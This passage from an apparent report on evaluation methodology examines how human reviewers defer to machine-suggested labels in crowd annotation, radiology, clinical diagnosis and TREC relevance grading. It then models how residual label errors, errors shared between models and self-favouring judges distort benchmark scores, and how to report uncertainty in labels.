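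The suggestions didn't save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may account for the extra time. These workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but did not do significantly better on the questions that tested their understanding. Those questions were easy, so a modest improvement would probably not have shown up in the scores.

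Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, using a measure called F1. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels that match the labels taken as true, and *recall* is the share of the true labels that the model gives. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the crowd gives a label to 20 quotes and GPT-4 gives it to 30, with 12 quotes in common. GPT-4's precision is 12/30, or 40%, its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its F1 is 0.48. If the workers then see GPT-4's labels and accept ten more of them, the crowd's list grows to 30 quotes, 22 of which are also on GPT-4's list. F1 rises to 0.73, even though GPT-4's labels are the same as before.

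In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen Llama's suggestions. The gain was largest for "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. There was no gain for "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where GPT-4 already scored 0.81 against the unaided workers' labels.

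The suggestions could also change what a health department learned from the conversations. Unaided workers found four quotes in which people said they based their vaccine decisions on data, while workers with GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

The experiment has limits. The themes are open to interpretation, and people's agreement on them in a pilot test was low to medium. The workers had no special knowledge of the subject, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might behave differently. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023. A current model would make fewer errors for reviewers to catch, but they might also trust it more, so the effect could now be smaller or larger.

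### Accepting a label because it is right

A high acceptance rate is as ambiguous as a low change rate, but the unaided group in the New York experiment helps to interpret it. Crowd workers who couldn't see GPT-4's labels gave about 40% of them, while those who could see them gave over 80%, so seeing the labels accounts for roughly half of those the workers accepted.

However, nobody knows whether those extra labels were mistakes, because there is no answer key to check them against. Unaided workers had to keep 20 labels in mind and may have missed some that applied, so the suggestions may have been useful reminders.

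Testing whether reviewers accept a label because it is right or because the machine suggested it requires items with known answers, a mix of right and wrong suggestions, and a record of how people judge the same items without suggestions. Suppose reviewers get 70% of items right without suggestions, 85% when the suggestion is right and 40% when it is wrong. Suppose also that the items the machine gets wrong are no harder to judge than the others. If the machine is right on 90% of items, reviewers who see its suggestions will be right on 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 40% = 80.5% of them.

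The suggestions have raised the reviewers' accuracy by more than ten points. But reviewers now correct only 40% of the machine's errors, whereas they would have labeled 70% of those items correctly on their own. They are also less accurate than the machine, because they overrule 15% of its correct labels. At these rates, if the machine were right on only 60% of items, the reviewers' accuracy would be 67%, slightly worse than without its help.

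### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Some of the best evidence about experts comes from radiology. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard classes for findings in breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

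In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial product that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from "certainly no aneurysm" to "certainly an aneurysm". The last two columns of the table show how often they chose the lowest rating where the software had raised a false alarm.

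| Experience | Correct category, right suggestion (Dratsch and colleagues) | Correct category, wrong suggestion (Dratsch and colleagues) | "Certainly no aneurysm", without AI (Kim and colleagues) | "Certainly no aneurysm", with false alarm (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

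When the suggested category for a mammogram was wrong, readers' accuracy was the share of wrong suggestions they corrected. The least experienced readers corrected about one in five, and the most experienced group corrected fewer than half. The latter group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

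The wrong suggestions may not have caused all of those errors. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the study did not compare these results with readings done without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have misclassified some of them anyway. The machine was also wrong on 30% of the 40 cases, which is probably more often than a hospital would tolerate. But the drop in accuracy is so large, and so clearly smaller among more experienced radiologists, that the suggestions very likely caused much of it.

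Kim and colleagues can separate the two causes better because each radiologist also judged the same arteries without the software. Inexperienced readers had at least a slight suspicion about 37% of the false-alarm sites without it and 77% with it, so the false alarms raised that share by about 40 percentage points. With the software, these readers recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of 30 false alarms, compared with nine without it.

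The most experienced readers didn't become more suspicious. However, there were only three, and the reference answers came from two senior neuroradiologists with similar training, which may have made the three look more accurate than they were. Only one scan had a confirming test, in which doctors inject dye to make the arteries visible.

The same software also helped inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with its marks. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A hospital might reasonably accept some unnecessary scans in exchange for these gains. The trade is less attractive for an answer key, because reviewers are supposed to remove the machine's false alarms as well as add what it missed.

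The breast cancer study *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* is consistent with the table. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases, while residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about as accurate as before. Practice at the specific task seems to protect people from being misled, which is another reason to recruit domain experts instead of highly qualified people from a neighbouring field.

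### Errors the machine leaves out

Reviewers may find it harder to notice what a machine has missed than to reject something it has marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which ten people read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked slightly less closely, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

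In another 14 cases, the tool raised a false alarm about a healthy breast. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases without the tool and 39% with it, so the false alarms did not mislead them overall. One reason may be that the tool attached a score to each mark. On one healthy mammogram, where the scores were 35% or lower, six readers wrongly flagged the case without the tool and two did with it.

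Both results could also have arisen because the readers, who all read without the tool first, were less willing to flag anything the second time. This would lower their detection of cancers and raise the number of healthy cases they cleared. AuntMinnie doesn't give their sensitivity on the 26 cases in which the tool was right, which would help decide between the explanations.

If the readers were reassured when the tool flagged nothing, ImagenWorld's annotators may also have overlooked faults that the software didn't list. The extra work of reporting those faults may also have discouraged annotators from adding the ones they did notice.

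*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, likewise describes an AI assistant that improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

### Physicians with a language model

Language models usually give fluent reasons for their suggestions, which may make the suggestions more persuasive than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

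Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician belonged to. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the gap came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

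The training evidently didn't make the physicians immune to wrong advice. But both groups had advice, so the trial shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, not whether they did worse than they would have with no advice. An earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals did include an unaided comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below the unaided level, while correct advice helped greatly.

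Physicians can also trust a model too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial in which some physicians could use a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores of the 50 participants as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with the model must have rejected some good advice or failed to get it out of the model. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, calls rejecting useful machine advice "algorithmic aversion".

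Laboratory studies with planted errors may also exaggerate how readily doctors copy a machine in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found that a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but notes can look alike overall even if doctors followed the chatbot in the few cases where it was wrong.

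### Relevance judgements at TREC

Medical studies are only a rough guide to how people label evaluation data. A closer case is the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST organises to compare search systems. Assessors read passages that the systems return for a query and grade each one from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). These grades determine each system's score.

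*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared fully manual grading with three methods that used GPT-4o. In the first, the model removed passages it labelled irrelevant, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades. In the second, the model also removed those passages, but assessors could see and change its grades for the rest. In the third, the model did all the grading.

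The researchers ranked 77 sets of search results twice, once by the human grades and once by the model's, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The scores in the table are higher when a system puts relevant passages near the top of its first 20 results.

| How the assessors worked | Queries | Average tau for single queries | Tau for the overall ranking |
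|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| Irrelevant passages removed, model's grades hidden | 29 | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| Irrelevant passages removed, model's grades shown | 30 | 0.718 | 0.867 |

Agreement on single queries was much higher when assessors saw the model's grades than when they worked fully manually. But part of that difference probably comes from removing passages, because the model and the assessor cannot disagree about a passage the assessor never sees. It is fairer to compare the two assisted methods, which differ only in whether assessors saw the grades. Tau was 0.616 when they did not see the grades and 0.718 when they did. Ignoring ties, the human and machine grades put about 81% of pairs of systems in the same order in the first case and 86% in the second.

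The individual grades also suggest that seeing the model's grade drew assessors toward it. On the fully manual queries, assessors gave the lower grade "highly relevant" to roughly 43% of the passages that the model graded "perfectly relevant". When they could see the model's grade, they did so for about 30%. These shares are approximate because they are calculated from rounded averages for the number of passages per query.

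However, each method covered different queries, and assessors chose the queries that interested them, so differences between the queries may explain some of the gap. Upadhyay and colleagues also lacked the time and budget to have two people grade the same query, so nobody knows how closely two unaided assessors would have agreed.

A disagreement between an assessor and a model also doesn't show which of them was right. For a query about high cancer rates on the east coast, an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Ashkenazi Jewish, or Eastern European, heritage. The model labeled the passage irrelevant, and the researchers agreed with the model, so the assessor would have given a better label by deferring to it.

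Differences on single queries mostly cancel out in the overall ranking, and all three human methods agree closely with the model. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the combined methods bring no obvious benefit to justify their extra cost over automatic grading. That conclusion is reasonable for ranking search systems, but it's less reassuring for an evaluation that reports an absolute score. The model graded more leniently than people did, which can raise every system's score without changing the order.

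### Can the interface or the pay reduce deference?

Small changes to a form can make a difference, as the pre-highlighted labels did in the New York experiment. Naming AI as the source seems to have mattered little, because the crowd accepted over 80% of the labels whether or not the plain line of suggestions mentioned AI.

According to RSNA, Thomas Dratsch, lead author of the mammography study, suggests showing users how confident the system is and teaching them how it reasons. In the other mammography experiment, the low scores that accompanied the false alarms may have served as a confidence signal. Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

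*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of one kind of warning. In the trial, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

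The ratings came from three language models of different families, so the physicians may have become more critical or may have followed a better machine. Which explanation is right hardly matters for patients, but it matters for an answer key. If all the models make the same mistake, the light turns green and the reviewer has even less reason to check.

Another option is to keep the machine's label away from the person. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, had several models label the clarifying questions that search engines ask, and sent an item to people only if the models were unsure or disagreed. They estimate that this cuts human work by 24% to 45% with no considerable loss of quality. Their human labels came from an older dataset whose annotators had never seen a model's output, so the models could not have influenced them. For the same reason, the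 study does not show how reviewers behave when they see a suggested label. The method also has a limitation, since an item would never reach a person if the models confidently agreed on the wrong label.

Dratsch also recommends making people feel accountable for their decisions. That works only if reviewers are held as accountable for accepting a wrong label as for changing a right one. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them. A form that asks reviewers to justify changes but not acceptances creates the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Requiring a reason for both would remove it but take more expert time per item.

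The effect of pay is still largely inferred. Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing whether workers under a different pay scheme would approve suggestions more quickly. A bonus for each changed label could encourage corrections, but it would also give reviewers a reason to change correct labels. Hourly pay removes the reward for accepting a label after 30 seconds, though a tired reviewer may still do it.

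## How does nominal sign-off change a model's score?

When a tired reviewer accepts a wrong label, the tested model can lose or gain a point. The total effect on the score depends on how many wrong labels the reviewer accepts and how the model answers those items.

### From the catch rate to wrong labels

Suppose a machine labels a set of items, and each label has a probability *e* of being wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong labels (the catch rate) and spoils a share *f* of the right ones by changing them. After review, a label can be wrong because the machine erred and the reviewer missed it, or because the machine was right and the reviewer spoiled it. Adding the two gives the residual label error, *r*:

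*r* = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the machine mislabels 15% of items and the reviewer corrects 20% of those errors and introduces no new ones, *r* is 0.15 × 0.8 = 12%. Nominal sign-off means a low *c*, and usually a low *f* too, because a reviewer who changes very few labels can't spoil many correct ones.

A reviewer who changes more labels can make the labels less accurate. Review reduces the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more wrong labels than they spoil right ones, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. If the machine is wrong on 2% of items, a reviewer who catches half of its errors but spoils 2% of its right labels raises the error rate to almost 3%.

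### From wrong labels to a wrong score

Assume that the grader applies the key without mistakes. On correctly labelled items, the model gets exactly the credit it deserves, so the whole distortion comes from the mislabelled ones. On those, let *s* be the chance that the model repeats the wrong label and *t* the chance that it gives the right answer. The model receives credit for a share *s* of them but deserves it for a share *t*. If *a* is its accuracy on the correctly labelled items, then:

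measured accuracy = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rs*

true accuracy = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rt*

measured accuracy − true accuracy = *r*(*s* − *t*)

The score is too high if the model repeats wrong labels more often than it gives the right answer instead, and too low if it repeats them less often. On yes/no items it must do one or the other, so *s* and *t* add up to 1. On other items it can also give a different wrong answer, which is correctly marked wrong.

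### A worked case

With the 12% residual error from above, a set of 1,000 yes/no items has 120 wrong labels. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% and its errors are unrelated to the labeller's. It then answers 96 of the 120 mislabelled items correctly, but those answers are marked wrong, while its 24 wrong answers are marked right. It therefore scores 72.8%.

Now suppose that the model is closely related to the labeller and repeats 90% of the wrong labels. It gains 108 undeserved points and loses 12, so it scores 89.6%. If reviewers had caught 80% of the labeller's errors instead of 20%, only 30 labels would be wrong, and the two scores would be 78.2% and 82.4%.

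| Model under test | True accuracy | Score if reviewers catch 20% of errors | Score if reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the labeller's | 80% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Repeats 90% of the wrong labels | 80% | 89.6% | 82.4% |
| Better model, errors unrelated | 85% | 76.6% | 82.9% |
| The labeller itself | 85% | 97% | 88% |
| A flawless model | 100% | 88% | 97% |

At the low catch rate, the relative scores 13 points higher than the better model, although it is really 5 points worse. The labeller loses points only where a reviewer corrected it, so it scores higher than even a model that never makes a mistake.

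*s* − *t* is 0.8 for the relative and −0.7 for the better model, a difference of 1.5. The relative therefore scores higher whenever 1.5 × *r* is more than 5 points, which means *r* is above 3.3%. If the labeller is wrong on 15% of items, reviewers would have to catch about 78% of its errors to keep these two models in the right order. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, even the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

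Adding more items doesn't correct the error caused by wrong labels. With 100 items, the first model's measured score of 72.8% has a margin of sampling error of about 9 points either way, which includes the true score of 80%. With 10,000 items labelled in the same way, the margin shrinks to about 1 point, and the evaluator can be very confident in a score that is about 7 points too low.

An upward bias is less likely when items have many possible answers. Let *g* be the share of mislabelled items that the model also gets wrong, and *h* the chance that its wrong answer matches the label. Then *s* = *gh* and *t* = 1 − *g*, so the score is too high only if *g* is greater than 1 / (1 + *h*). The threshold is 50% for yes/no items, where *h* is 1, and 62.5% if *h* is 60%. When wrong answers vary widely, *h* is small and wrong labels nearly always lower the score. This fits the physics benchmarks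 that Ansari and colleagues audited, where a model had little chance of repeating a contributor's arithmetic error. They also warn that developers who optimise for scores on flawed benchmarks may train models to give wrong answers. With machine labels, such training would increase *s* and raise the score because the model would match more of the wrong labels.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

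Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured *h* directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

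Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An evaluator therefore can't rule out shared errors just by choosing a labeller from another company.

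Kim and colleagues also tried the extreme form of nominal sign-off, in which nobody corrects the labels. They used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against it. Models weaker than the labelling model generally scored too high, especially those from the same provider, and stronger ones scored too low. A stronger model gets no credit for items it answers correctly and the labeller got wrong, so a key like this hides progress beyond the labeller's level.

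Newer models seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If each model is wrong on 8% of pairs, this means that when one errs, a given other model makes the same error about 60% of the time.

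Suppose one of these models labels such a set, reviewers catch 20% of its errors, and a model from another company is tested on it. The residual error is 6.4%, *s* is about 0.6 and *t* about 0.4, so the tested model's score is about 1.3 points too high. An equally accurate model whose errors are unrelated to the labeling model's would score about 5.4 points too low, nearly 7 points below the first tested model.

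Using a different company's model as the labeller would hardly have changed the overlap, since Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight models was only 0.07. But the small models were right on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so using one as the labeller would introduce many more errors.

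These measurements may overstate how many real mistakes the models share, because the reference labels can also be wrong. If a label is wrong and three models all answer correctly, the comparison counts this as a shared error. Suppose 4% of the reference labels were wrong and all three leading models got those pairs right. Even if their real mistakes were independent, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that label noise had a small effect, but they report this result for ten weaker judges, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter.

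*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) checked by hand the questions on which four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. There were six among 198 GPQA questions and none among 530 mathematics problems. The researchers judged four of the six to be genuine shared errors. In one of those four, every model gave an energy per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. An auditor as strict as the Yale team might have called that a flaw in the question.

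The overlap in wrong answers also varies greatly between pairs of models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. On GPQA's hardest subset, this ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs. They also measured how similarly two models write by comparing how well a file-compression program compresses their texts together and separately, after adjusting for character frequencies. The pairs with the least similar writing had about half as much overlap above chance as the pairs with the most similar writing. An evaluator could use this method to look for a labeller unlike the models under test, although it predicts the overlap only loosely.

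The value of *s* for two models also depends on the task, so no single value works for every evaluation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74 over 568 questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks. Forecasters naturally miss the same surprises, which accounts for part of the higher figure.

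On tasks without a provable answer, models may interpret the material in the same way rather than make the same mistake. In the New York experiment, seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed people's labels, which raised GPT-4's own F1. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* also scored Llama 3.1 directly against GPT-4's labels. Llama's F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the labels of unaided workers. If people had signed off GPT-4's labels without reading them, Llama's F1 would have been 0.18 higher with no improvement in its work.

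### Judges that favour related models

Some labels are grades that a model gives to other models' responses. If the grading model favours certain models, its errors directly raise those models' scores, even if they wouldn't make the same mistakes themselves.

This favouritism is hard to measure because a judge from a strong model family may prefer that family's responses because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with this by comparing how different judges rated the same family. They had models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of responses to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No model judged its own responses. Counting ties as half, Qwen responses won 62.0% of their comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Every family scored higher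 under its own family's judge, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma), with an average of 6.7.

Awuni and colleagues found that the effect didn't shrink when they controlled for human judgements of quality. The two people who made those judgements had a kappa of only 0.48, so they could have missed small differences in quality. Familiarity may explain part of the effect, since text from a judge's own model family was easier for it to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

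Other studies also found that judges can favour models from their own family, but they differ on which judges do. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Among models that work with images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that Qwen-based judges favoured other Qwen-based models in nine of the 12 possible pairings.

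A link through training data can bias a judge more than a shared brand does. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on another model's text. The bias averaged 19.3% when that other model had learned from the judge and wrote its text in response to the same instructions. It was 8.9% when the other model came from the judge's own series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family. Developers don't always disclose which models wrote their training data, so an evaluator may not know that a tested model learned indirectly from the judge.

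Human sign-off removes this bias only to the extent that reviewers reverse the undeserved grades. If a judge adds 6.7 points to a related model's score and reviewers reverse a fifth of the grades responsible, about 5.4 points remain.

Readers can rarely tell from finished results whether a model gained this way. In ContentBench, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had to agree on every label before Haman checked it. The five best of the 59 low-cost models he tested all came from Google or OpenAI, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. The best model from another company, GLM 4 32B, scored 98.7%. Google and OpenAI may make the best low-cost models, but six mislabelled posts out of 1,000 would also be enough to explain GLM's 1.1-point gap to the top model, if the top model repeated every wrong label and GLM classified those posts correctly.

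### Why agreement doesn't reveal the problem

Careless checking raises the agreement between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of the machine's labels unread, and each chooses independently which ones to accept. Both accept the machine's label unread on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items, so they agree on at least 81% of items however bad the labels are.

Their actual agreement will be much higher. Suppose the machine is wrong on 15% of yes/no items, and each reviewer correctly answers every item they read. They disagree only when the machine's label is wrong and exactly one of them reads the item, which happens on 0.15 × 0.18 = 2.7% of items. The table compares them with two reviewers who label every item without seeing the machine's label and each make independent errors on 10% of items. In both cases, an expert then settles every disagreement correctly, and yes and no are equally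 common.

| | Each accepts 90% of labels unread | Each labels every item independently |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 97.3% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Labels wrong after adjudication | 12.2% | 1% |

The careless pair of reviewers looks far more reliable but leaves twelve times as many wrong labels. Adjudication doesn't fix their answer key, because the adjudicator never sees an item on which both reviewers accepted the same wrong label. Kappa's correction for chance doesn't help either, because the two reviewers' labels aren't independent.

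The same problem affects panels of machine judges. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Their ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4. A majority vote among those three was right on 93.3% of pairs, barely more than the 92% they averaged individually. A human reviewer might reasonably check less carefully when all three agree, but the second and third judgments add little to the first.

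Ignoring shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared two significance tests on samples of 100 pairs from one part of the benchmark. One test counted every judge's vote separately, and the other treated each pair as a single observation. In 28% of the samples, only the test that counted votes separately found a significant difference.

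### When sign-off does little harm

Since *s* − *t* lies between −1 and 1, the score can't be off by more than *r*. If a labeller is wrong on 1% of items and reviewers don't replace any correct labels with wrong ones, each model's score is off by at most 1 percentage point, even if nobody reads the labels. The gap between two models can be off by up to 2 points. Labels this accurate are good enough to distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that scores 90%, but not to rank several models that all score between 97% and 99%. The evaluator also needs good evidence that the labeller is this accurate, which the approvals can't provide.

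Less accurate labels can still support a comparison if their errors are unrelated to the differences between the models. On yes/no items, a model with unrelated errors has *t* equal to its true accuracy and *s* equal to the rest, so the formula becomes:

measured accuracy = *r* + (1 − 2*r*) × true accuracy

All such models keep their rank, but the gaps between their scores shrink. With 12% of labels wrong, a true lead of 5 points appears as 3.8. HLE-Verified's correction of Humanity's Last Exam is a good real example, though most of the wrong answers there came from people. The correction raised scores without changing the models' order.

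A developer comparing two settings of the same model may be in a similar position, because both versions probably repeat the labeller's errors about equally often. It would be riskier to use the same labels to compare that model with a competitor's, or to decide whether a score has crossed a safety threshold. If a developer requires extra safeguards for models that score above 75%, the unrelated model in the worked case would not receive them, because it scores 72.8% despite a true accuracy of 80%.

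## How should a result state its uncertainty about labels?

The usual margin of error would not have warned that developer about the wrong labels. Evaluators calculate it from the score and the number of items alone:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / number of items)

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the formula gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. It treats the items as a random draw from a large supply of similar questions, and the margin shows how much the score would typically vary from one draw to the next. The formula also assumes that every label is right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that existing methods for putting error bars on benchmark scores make the same assumption even when a language model does the grading.

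Adding items narrows the margin of sampling error by averaging out the luck of the draw, but it doesn't remove bias in the labels. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. They had it grade 1,000 responses at each of 21 levels of true accuracy and repeated this 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of runs, but the usual interval almost never contained it, except at a few levels. The judge's two kinds of mistake balance when a model is right 75% of the time. It overrates models below that level and underrates those above it, so its scores are trustworthy only near 75%.

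A result therefore needs a separate statement about the uncertainty in its labels. The more expert time the evaluator has, the more precise this statement can be.

### Bounds from unresolved items

The easiest way to state uncertainty about labels is to give the lowest and highest possible accuracy, which requires no new labels, only a count of the items that nobody could settle. *HLE-Verified* certified 1,811 of HLE's 2,500 questions and left 689 uncertain. A model that scores 60% on the certified questions has about 1,087 right answers. Its accuracy on the full set is 43.5% if all its answers to the other 689 are wrong and 71.0% if they are all right.

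lowest possible accuracy = right answers / all items

highest possible accuracy = (right answers + unresolved items) / all items

The range is 27.6 points wide, equal to the share of unresolved items, because it allows for any score on those items. The uncertain questions are not a random subset, so the model would not necessarily score 60% on them too. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage of checking unchanged, over 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine were valid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, only 22% to 30% were, and reviewers couldn't decide about most of the rest. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in engineering would probably do worse on the uncertain questions than on the certified ones.

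The upper bound also assumes that every uncertain question has a right answer. *HLE-Verified* marked a question as uncertain if settling it would take either specialist knowledge that its reviewers lacked or non-standard assumptions. A specialist can settle the first kind, but the second kind may have no single right answer, in which case measuring a model's accuracy on them makes little sense. An evaluator who can tell which questions are unanswerable should drop them from the total and state how many were dropped.

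Bounds can be more useful for comparing models, if the evaluator has saved the responses. Suppose a second model scores 55% on the certified questions. Its range, 39.8% to 67.4%, overlaps almost completely with the first model's. But if the two models gave the same answer to 500 of the uncertain questions, those 500 can't affect the gap between the models' scores, whatever the right answers are. The other 189 could shift the gap by at most 7.6 points in either direction, so the first model's lead on the full set lies between −3.9 and 11.2 points. This rules out a large lead for the second model, but doesn't show which model is better.

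### A random audit that finds no errors

An evaluator with some expert time can have experts independently label a random sample of items. Suppose they check *n* items and find no wrong labels. If a share *e* of all the labels were wrong, the probability of this would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3/*n* of the labels are wrong. This limit is about 3% after 100 checks with no errors, and about 1% after 300.

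Wrong labels can't move a score by more than their share of the items. If at most 3% of the labels are wrong, the result on 500 items could read "80%, ± 3.5 points for the choice of items, and up to 3 points either way for label errors." It is better to state the two uncertainties separately, because only the first would shrink if the evaluator added items with labels of the same quality.

If the experts do find errors, the evaluator can report a range for the error rate instead. Five wrong labels in 100 would be consistent with a rate of about 2% to 11%.

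A clean audit of a whole set is much weaker evidence about any one subject. If 20 of the 100 audited items were in physics, up to about 14% of the physics labels could still be wrong. An evaluator who wants to publish a separate physics score needs to audit more physics items.

If the auditor's catch rate, *c*, is below 100%, the limit rises to about 3 / (*n* × *c*). After 100 clean checks, the limit is 6% for an auditor who catches half of the errors and 15% for one who sees the machine's labels and catches only 20%.

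### Correcting a score with expert labels

When an audit finds many errors, the evaluator can use them to correct the score. *Prediction-powered inference* is a method for combining a large number of cheap machine labels with a small number of expert ones:

corrected score = score on the machine-labelled items + average of (score by expert label − score by machine label) on the audited items

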